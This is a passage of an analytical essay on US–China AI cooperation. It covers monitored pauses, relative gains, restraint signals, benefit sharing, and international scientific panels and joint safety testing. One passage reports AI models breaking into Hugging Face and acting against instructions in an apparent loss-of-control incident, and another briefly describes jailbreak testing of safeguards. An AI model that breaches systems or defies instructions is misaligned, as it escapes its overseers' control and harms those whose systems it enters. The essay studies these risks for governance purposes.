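The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control over the future is worth another 4, which rivals in an open race share equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and breaking out while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each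 state does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

The leader now proposes an amount of monitoring. If the follower agrees, both pay for it in advance, and each then decides whether to comply or break out. Inspectors may find evidence of a breakout within the response window, the time in which the other state can still act. If they do, that state can restart its own program and turn the breakout into an ordinary race.

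The state's threat to restart development deters the other side only if the state would want to carry it out. With these payoffs it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Restarting wins back half of strategic control. That half is worth 2, or 1.2 after allowing for the 40% chance that neither side survives the race. Subtracting 0.6 for extra development spending and 0.2 for the higher risk of catastrophe leaves a net gain of 0.4.

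Critics see a weakness in agreements that leave both sides able to restart, because either side could defect suddenly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement built on verification would probably still be stable, provided that verification addresses the risks that motivate it. A defector would find it harder to build a large lead, so it would have less to gain.

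Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a state were cheating, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is exp(−*mw*). A cheater then gets *T*, and otherwise it gets *R*. On average, cheating is no better than cooperating when

*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)) / *w*.

With a window of 12 months, this comes to ln(2.2/1.5) / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. Each state also has to be willing to pay. It will spend no more on monitoring than it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so if one unit of *m* costs it *η*,

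*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*.

Gan sets *η* at 27, which makes the limit 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. This is more than the 0.032 that deterrence requires, so both states can accept the agreement and keep to it.

The agreement needs little monitoring to make restraint worthwhile. At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation and have only about a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window. This is enough because a successful cheater gains only 0.7 over cooperation but loses 1.5 if caught in time.

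It also means that a state that did break out would succeed about 68% of the time. Deterrence discourages states from cheating but does little to stop one that cheats anyway. To hold a breakout's chance of success to 10%, a government would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either state would pay for. The governments in Gan's model care only about average payoffs, but a real government might refuse to risk its survival on an estimate of how tempted its rival is to cheat.

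### Why each side must still expect the other to comply

Even with enough monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium of Gan's game. A state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, since inspectors may not catch the rival in time.

Once monitoring exceeds the minimum, it in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to comply if it is confident enough that the other will. How confident it must be follows from Gan's payoffs, with a 12-month window for both states.

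| Findings a month | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Confidence needed in the rival | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 68% | 100% | 1.6 |
| 0.045 | 58% | 52% | 1.3 |
| 0.056 | 51% | 36% | 1.0 |

Gan points out that both states prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating. But at that level, a state does no better by complying than by cheating, even if it is certain its rival will comply, and any doubt makes racing the better choice. If both spend the most they are willing to on monitoring, each needs to be only 36% confident in the other, but the agreement is then worth no more to them than the race. A sensible agreement would set monitoring somewhere between these levels, with the extra spending going toward reassuring each state about the other.

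Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that imperfect verification can be enough, even in the game they reject, which is the one Gan uses. Monitoring in their own game only has to give two willing states confidence in each other, while in Gan's it also has to remove a real temptation to defect, which makes it more expensive.

### Why the response window shrinks

A pause in research does not stop the construction of data centers, and Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. Each doubling raises research capacity by a factor of about 1.4, so capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out one year into the pause starts from the same capability as when the pause began but with twice the research capacity, so it catches up with the leader sooner.

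| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

With a limit of 0.056 findings a month, deterring a breakout is worthwhile for the states only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The window falls below this at month 18.9. At month 24 the leader is as far ahead as on the first day and the states could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would leave each of them with 0.70, less than the 1.0 they get by racing.

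A detection rule that is adequate at the start can also become useless later. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect a breakout within a year. If a follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier. Gan notes that American officials preparing for the START nuclear treaty in 1989 made a related distinction between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time.

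The cost of monitoring has a large effect on how long the agreement can last. If it is half as high, a window of about 3.4 months is enough, and cooperation is supportable until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in Gan's example. After that, the game no longer applies because the scheduled restart comes before a breakout could succeed, not because deterrence has become too costly. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is supportable.

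The date of 18.9 months assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it learns of a breakout. If restarting takes one month, the date falls to 14.8 months, and if it takes two, to 10.9. The date also falls to 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement that limited the stock of chips as well as their use would slow that growth directly, though Gan does not model one.

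The parties could also lengthen the agreement by making cooperation worth more. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this too, the chance of catastrophe during cooperation falls. Gan applies the simulated reduction of about a third to the assumed 10% risk, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 and moves the date from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Better security for the leader's algorithms would also help, by slowing their diffusion to the follower. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

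### How firm the dates are

The shrinking window follows from the growth of compute and is the firmer part of Gan's argument. The dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also illustrative. That cost covers only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might expose. The model also has no false alarms, and it lets states buy findings at a fixed price, regardless of what evidence inspectors would actually collect.

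The model also does not show that a breakout by the follower would be decisive. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first. The payoffs therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it before its rival recovers.

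Gan also assumes a follower that depends mostly on the leader's discoveries. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Such rivals could never begin an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, but they could if monitoring cost half as much. If the two were also equal in capability, any breakout would put the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement would be possible only if a small lead were not decisive. The rivals could sustain cooperation until month 12.4 if a lead had to reach 12 months to be decisive, but not at all if six months were enough.

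The game may make cooperation look harder than it is because it covers only one round of decisions, so the states cannot earn a reputation by renewing the agreement several times. This leaves out the shadow of the future, one of the main reasons Axelrod and Keohane gave for expecting rivals to cooperate.

A more dangerous race can make cooperation harder to sustain. The 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race is half the 80% in Gan's own simulations. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader would rather stay paused than answer the follower's breakout with such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If an open race instead carries a 28% risk,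 the threat is believable from the first day, but the states gain so little by avoiding the race that monitoring is worthwhile for only a few days.

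## Cooperation when each side fears the other will gain more

Monitoring reassures states that fear being cheated, but it does not address a second realist objection: even if both sides would keep an agreement, a state may refuse it because its rival would gain more and could later use that advantage against it.

A state's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off it is than it would be without one. Its relative gain is how much more it gains than its rival. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that states must care mainly about relative gains. A state can't be sure of its rivals' intentions or count on others to rescue it, so it is safest when it is stronger than its rivals. A deal that makes it richer can still leave it less safe if a rival gains more. This danger remains even if both sides comply fully, because the rival can turn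 its gains into military power.

Mearsheimer applies the argument to trade as well as arms, since military strength depends on economic strength. This weakens the case for rivals to start by cooperating on commercial AI and leave military matters for later.

### A formula for refusing a good deal

Mearsheimer took the objection from the political scientist Joseph Grieco. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that liberal institutionalists had misunderstood what realists mean by anarchy and so underestimated how much it discourages cooperation. Grieco put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces and criticizes:

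U = V − k(W − V)

Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is now its partner's payoff, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between the two payoffs. Grieco thought *k* was above zero even between allies.

In Lieshout's example, a state expects to gain 25 from a deal and its partner expects to gain 60. The state values the deal at its own gain minus *k* times the gap of 35, where *k* is the weight it gives to that gap. If *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it accepts. It refuses once *k* exceeds 25/35, or about 0.71. At *k* = 1, the deal is worth −10 to the state, even though it would gain 25.

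More generally, the state refuses whenever its partner would gain more than 1 + 1/*k* times what the state itself would gain. The limit is twice as much at *k* = 1 and one and a half times as much at *k* = 2. Making the deal bigger does not help if the proportions stay the same, so a state that refuses a gain of 25 when its partner would gain 60 will also refuse 250 when its partner would gain 600. But it will accept an equal split however large *k* is.

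Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A weak state may join an alliance that benefits its partner far more, because the alternative is destruction. Suppose a state with *k* = 1 refuses the deal and gains nothing, while its rival gains 50. This is as bad for the state as losing 50, so it should have taken the deal. With AI, the alternative to an agreement is likely to be a race rather than a standstill. A state that expects to lose the race has less reason to refuse unequal terms than one that expects to win.

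Mearsheimer cites three studies as evidence that relative gains matter in practice. Stephen Krasner found that governments negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who would gain more. Grieco found much the same in talks between the United States and the European Community on reducing non-tariff trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno found it in American policy toward Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These governments were all allies, which suggests that the concern must be common but also makes the studies poor evidence that fear of attack causes it. The political scientist Robert Powell made this second point about the trade talks, and Mearsheimer agreed. Commercial rivalry may be enough to make governments care who gains more.

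### When unequal gains matter less

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) offered a different account of the dispute, which scholars had usually traced to different assumptions about what states want. As Mearsheimer describes Powell's model, relative gains matter when fighting would do a state so little harm that it could use its advantage by force. When war would be very damaging, states can concentrate on their own gains.

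This gives *k* a more concrete meaning. Suppose that gaining more makes the partner more likely to attack later, and that the state would lose 1,000 in an attack. The state gains 25 from the deal, so it should refuse if the deal raises the chance of attack by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the increase is only one point, it should accept, even though the gap in gains is the same.

Mearsheimer replies that it is hard to tell which weapons favor defense. Nuclear weapons favor defense when each side can destroy the other, yet the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely for relative advantage throughout the Cold War. That competition is good evidence against the idea that states stop caring about relative gains when war would be very destructive, but it does not show that they stop cooperating. Mearsheimer acknowledges that the superpowers signed several arms control agreements,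 and argues that they could do so because the terms roughly matched the distribution of power.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argues that with more states, each has less to fear from any one partner, partly because it can form coalitions with others. For example, if a state makes separate deals with ten partners, and each deal brings it 10 and the partner 12, it gains slightly less than its partner in every deal but 100 in total, while each partner gains 12. If the partners also make such deals among themselves, a state that refuses to take part falls behind all of them.

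Keohane and Martin conclude from Snidal's work that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect when there are more than two states or when the absolute gains are large. Snidal was more cautious and allowed that they could still matter among a small number of states or very unequal ones. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal assumed, for example, that partners share the gains equally, however large they are, which Mearsheimer says removes the problem by assumption.

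Keohane and Martin also argue that disputes over who gains more make institutions more useful. When several agreements would benefit both sides but divide the gains differently, an institution can provide a focal point. It can also show states how the gains are being divided and help even them out over time, for example by publishing alliance members' military spending.

Sharing information can confirm a rival's fear if the figures show that the other side is pulling ahead. To reduce that fear, an agreement would also need a way to correct the imbalance, such as a payment or a change in the limits. Mearsheimer found no evidence that liberal institutionalists believed institutions could help when states care deeply about relative gains. Keohane and Martin's reply shows that they do believe this, but it explains how institutions could help more than it documents cases where they have.

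### Two leading countries and one shared danger

AI meets the realists' conditions unusually well. The United States and China are the two leading countries, and Chatham House notes that together they outspend the rest of the world. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment at $98 billion in 2025, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Other countries can join coalitions, but none of them could easily make up for one leader falling far behind the other.

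A small lead in AI may grow, because a country can use better AI to develop the next generation. If the lead became large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the leading country could turn its advantage into military force much more easily than either superpower could during the Cold War. No one knows whether a lead could become that large, but a government that thinks it could has reason to worry about an agreement that benefits its rival even slightly more.

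A shared risk of catastrophe, by contrast, makes cooperation easier. In the earlier deal, one state gains 25 and the other 60. Suppose that losing control of AI would reduce each state's payoff by 1,000. If the agreement makes this 10 percentage points less likely, each state gains another 100, for totals of 125 and 160. The gap is still 35, but the first state now refuses only if *k* exceeds about 3.6, compared with 0.71 before. It would accept an increase of up to 12.5 percentage points in the chance of a later attack, compared with 2.5 before.

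Large absolute gains help here because both sides receive them equally, whereas multiplying 25 and 60 by ten did not help. But the extra 100 counts only if the government believes the danger is real. A government that believes a lead would be decisive and dismisses the risk of losing control has the strongest reason both to race and to reject unequal terms.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

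Chatham House makes the realist case that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to model weights. It therefore calls enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present". It adds that the United States currently prefers to shield its companies from any regulation, and that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when governments stand to lose more from inaction than from coordination.

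The paper made this argument before the two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. But neither that agreement nor the leaders' statements in November set enforceable limits, so the argument still applies.

American companies would bear the costs of a treaty, but a treaty could limit what Chinese developers do, which domestic regulation cannot. The United States therefore has some incentive to sign one if it takes the danger from Chinese AI seriously. According to Chatham House, China objects to a particular kind of inspection. That objection would lose much of its force if inspectors could check compliance without seeing the model weights.

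Export controls make the problem of relative gains harder. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, although its companies lose business as a result. One would expect this of a state that will give up some of its own gains to keep its rival from gaining more. Chinese leaders can reasonably ask whether such a state would accept an agreement under which China caught up.

In October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

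Either government can describe its controls as a safety measure, and it may be telling the truth, but a control meant to prevent misuse can look the same from abroad as one meant to hold a rival back. A government could make its purpose clearer by stating what would lead it to lift the control. The other side can meet a set of safety checks, but an agreement will be much harder if the condition is that it must stay behind.

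An agreement to freeze AI development at current levels would favor the leading country. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) offers a parallel in the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after 1962. India got less than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed did not change who held the land. India still signed, so states will sometimes accept such a loss. A country that is behind in AI might find the loss harder to accept, because a lead in AI can grow, while a border stays where it is.

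### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A leading country that will not give up its advantage could try to convince others that it won't exploit that advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The paper focuses on a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a country get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily provide one. But a rival that expected AI to give the United States such an advantage might start a preventive war to stop the country before it became too strong.

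Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten the survival of other countries even if it easily could. They model this as a game in which the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the follower decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

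For example, suppose that peace is worth zero to both sides and that each would lose 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, and the follower would lose 200. A restrained leader would gain nothing by exploiting its advantage.

In the model, the leader cannot prove its good intentions by spending a lot of money. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because avoiding the war also lets it collect 100 later. The follower learns nothing from the spending, because an aggressive leader would pay any sum that a restrained one would.

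A signal can still work if it makes exploitation unprofitable. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost. For the figures above, the results are as follows.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent now | Now, whatever it does later | No |
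| Installment cost, such as the upkeep of a base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as assets held by a third party | Now, but it recovers them if it shows restraint | Yes, if the assets are worth at least 100 |

The two signals that work do not usually reveal to the follower whether the leader is aggressive or restrained, because both kinds of leader send the signal and then hold back. The exception is an aggressive leader that would rather fight early than leave a decisive advantage unused. Such a leader may decline to send a signal that a restrained leader would send.

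A public promise is the easiest signal to arrange, but the penalty for breaking it is probably too small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they could do little to a country that had come to dominate them. The prospect of future dealings, or "shadow of the future", which supports cooperation in a repeated game, is therefore weakest if the leading country becomes dominant, the outcome the follower fears most.

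Escrow, in which a third party holds assets, would provide a more concrete penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But an aggressive leader might take the chips back by force, and a country made very rich by AI might not miss them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything so drastic today.

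They also discuss milder steps, including a requirement to consult Congress before a first strike and rules in AI developers' specifications requiring models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They think several such measures together might reassure a rival, though none would be enough alone. Some could backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for instance, might lead a rival to expect such weapons soon.

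With the figures above, the follower attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance that the leader will exploit its advantage, because 10% of 200 equals the cost of a war. Patell and Guest show that a signal can fail for this reason if a change of leaders might later make a restrained government aggressive. Their calculation also requires the later government to expect a gain of more than 100 from domination, because otherwise a penalty of 100 would deter it too.

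An uncertain follower is easier for the leader to reassure. If the follower thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage at all, and a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, it can tolerate up to a 40% chance that the United States would exploit the advantage. The overall risk would then be 10% (50% × 50% × 40%). Restraint therefore looks most useful when rivals are worried but unsure. When rivals are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, Patell and Guest think it would take significant policy effort and technical breakthroughs to reassure them.

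### Sharing the gains

Another remedy is for the leader to share some of its gains from AI with the follower. In Grieco's formula, small transfers can have a large effect because they both raise the follower's payoff and narrow the gap. At *k* = 1, the follower refuses a deal that brings it 25 and the leader 60. If the leader hands over 4, the payoffs become 29 and 56, and the follower accepts because the deal is now worth 29 − 27 = 2 to it.

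The transfer lowers the deal's value to the leader by more than 4 if the leader also cares about relative gains. With the same *k*, that value falls from 60 + 35 = 95 to 56 + 27 = 83. The leader will still agree if it expects less than 83 without a deal, but it may expect more if it is confident of winning the race.

The kind of benefit the leader shares matters as much as the amount. If the leader provides AI services from its own data centers, it keeps control of the models, but the follower has to worry that the leader will cut off access. If the leader hands over chips, model weights or research, the follower's gain is secure, but the leader cannot take them back and the follower can use them to catch up. In Gan's model of a pause, the leader has less time to respond to a breakout when discoveries spread to the follower faster. A generous agreement to share chips, weights or research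 would therefore need more monitoring.

Medicines and other products of AI research are safer to share. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would also benefit if the United States used AI to eradicate diseases, and that diplomats could emphasize such common interests. Mearsheimer's argument about economic strength still applies, since a healthier and richer rival can afford a stronger army. But a vaccine contributes to military strength only indirectly, and a leading country that refuses to share even such products is unlikely to accept any agreement that helps its rival.

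Benefit sharing might also bring in countries without leading developers. Chatham House reports that many of them care more about access to AI infrastructure, training data and computing power than about writing their own rules. They might support limits on the most dangerous systems in return for reliable access to safer ones. The two leading countries would still be rivals and would still have to agree on what to share.

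The leader could spread the benefits over many years and stop them if inspectors found a violation. The follower would then have more to lose by cheating, and the leader would not have to hand over everything before it knew whether the follower would comply. The follower would need protection against a leader that invented a violation to withhold the benefits, so the two would have to agree in advance on who judges the evidence.

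## Sharing scientific assessments and test results

Rivals that fear losing control of AI enough face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so their chances of agreeing depend partly on what they believe about its dangers. Liberal institutionalists therefore have reason to involve scientists as well as inspectors. If both governments accept the same evidence of danger, they can see that they share an interest in slowing down.

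Each government also has to think that the other is convinced of the danger. Suppose A and B face the trust dilemma, in which A does better to hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. A fears losing control of AI but sees only a 40% chance that B shares this fear, and B will race if it doesn't. A will therefore race too, although it would prefer mutual restraint. A scientific assessment that both governments publicly accept could raise A's estimate, which A could not do by studying the danger privately.

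Companies, universities and government institutes test models and record what goes wrong. Experts interpret the results, and officials use their assessments to write rules or negotiate. In 2025, for example, three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A foreign government has little reason to accept a company's own findings, so it needs experts it trusts to assess the evidence.

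### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, commissioned a regular scientific review of general-purpose AI. Its latest full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's leadership. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

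A yearly review has trouble keeping up with AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this is why they began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions.

There is some evidence that the review has influenced governments, including China's. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a policy dialogue in which participants noted that the review's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. The remarks were anonymous, and borrowing a classification falls far short of accepting limits. But two governments that classify risks the same way will spend less time arguing over terms.

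### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws its members from more of the world and has a formal link to governments. The UN General Assembly set the Panel's mandate in an August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce one report a year, along with shorter briefs, and may not prescribe policy. The resolution excludes military AI, so the Panel cannot examine the risk that a faulty military system will misread a rival's actions.

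The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States later opposed the Panel's membership. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favor. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. This is a realist objection to shared science. A state that expects its rivals to influence an institution will also distrust that institution's information.

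The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

The Panel can respond to events more quickly through its briefs. In September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Panel published an assessment of the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarizes the findings. Researchers had long warned that control could fail if a system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. In this incident, all three were present outside a laboratory. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of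 control, but it did not consider that uncertainty reassuring. Two days after the assessment was published, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted dangerously and against instructions.

The briefs come out quickly but receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By comparison, the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment.

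Critics also question the Panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the Panel's 40 members work primarily for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel named its funders but not the amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. They also find that the Panel relies heavily on developers' tests of their own systems after warning against doing so. They do not claim that anyone has captured the Panel. Their more important complaint for relations between rivals is that the Panel, whose mandate is to document where scientists disagree, presents their views as a broad consensus and says only that no member endorses every point. A government that doubts the consensus therefore can't see whether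 any of the experts share its doubts.

Tucker and colleagues could not tell in July whether governments would filter the Panel's findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since stated that its findings need no UN review or approval. This protects the scientists, but it also limits how much their reports can help cooperation. Governments approve the climate panel's summary line by line, which lets them weaken it but also makes it awkward to reject later. No government has to accept the AI Panel's reports. A report could persuade A's leaders that AI is dangerous and still leave them thinking there is a 40% chance that B's leaders agree.

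### What the Geneva meeting produced

Governments are supposed to take up the Panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker emphasized adoption and economic growth.

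The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs and no binding commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills.
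- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The last point supports the institutionalist case in general terms, but none of the four points includes the Panel's warning that safeguards are falling behind. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups made the more specific request that the summary contain red lines, including a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

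Governments may have had other priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Panel's report also came out only five days before the meeting.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Unlike the Geneva co-chairs, its co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on common priorities, so the meeting will be a better test of whether the Panel's evidence has changed any government's position.

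### Tests that several governments run together

Governments also need to know how to interpret each other's test results. If a British institute finds that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and a Japanese institute finds that it refuses 85%, the difference might come from the language, the wording of the requests or what each institute counts as a refusal. Neither institute can rely on the other's figure until they know the cause.

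The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members that included the United States but not China. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that the new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of testing. Britain now coordinates the network.

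In a pilot exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model by the American company Meta, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text. They used two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and documented their methods so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the scores.

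Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The testers used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades.

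The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The automated grader was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so it may account for part of any apparent difference between them. The testers concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture, more thoroughly tested instructions for the grader and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers. A government that read only the final scores would have missed these problems.

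A third exercise, in July 2025, extended this work to AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out its advice on one common method in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

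So far this cooperation has mainly helped allies read each other's results. UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants in the agent exercise, and China remains outside the network. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 an academy backed by the Chinese government launched its own international initiative to pool testing resources. If the two efforts develop separately, Washington and Beijing could each end up with tests that it considers sound but the other cannot interpret.

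### Which safety research rivals could share

Cooperation on testing is easier among allies because a good test can reveal something that a rival could use. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of research by asking whether joint work would

- advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide,
- help the rival's capabilities more than one's own,
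- expose other sensitive information, or
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

Verification methods, which are ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, are one of the two areas that come out best. They can confirm what a party has already declared without revealing anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used also probably does nothing to improve the model.

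Joint work on verification still carries some risk. A rival that helps design a check could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Designing checks for AI chips may also require detailed knowledge of the hardware, which governments may not want to share.

The other promising area is shared protocols, such as common definitions and standards for safety practices. They mostly contain what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The danger is that governments and companies can push for standards that favor their own interests.

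Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder. Computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Evaluators use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once one such technique. A developer who wants a model to have dangerous abilities can also use tests for those abilities to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. Most of the network's language exercise would meet this standard, but its work on cybersecurity agents would be harder to share with China.

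The comparison is based on judgment rather than a record of past leaks, and it considers the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. Protocols look safe partly because they contain little that is new, so they may also achieve less. The case for cooperating on verification is stronger, because a monitored agreement cannot work without it.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

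### Twenty years of practice before the test ban

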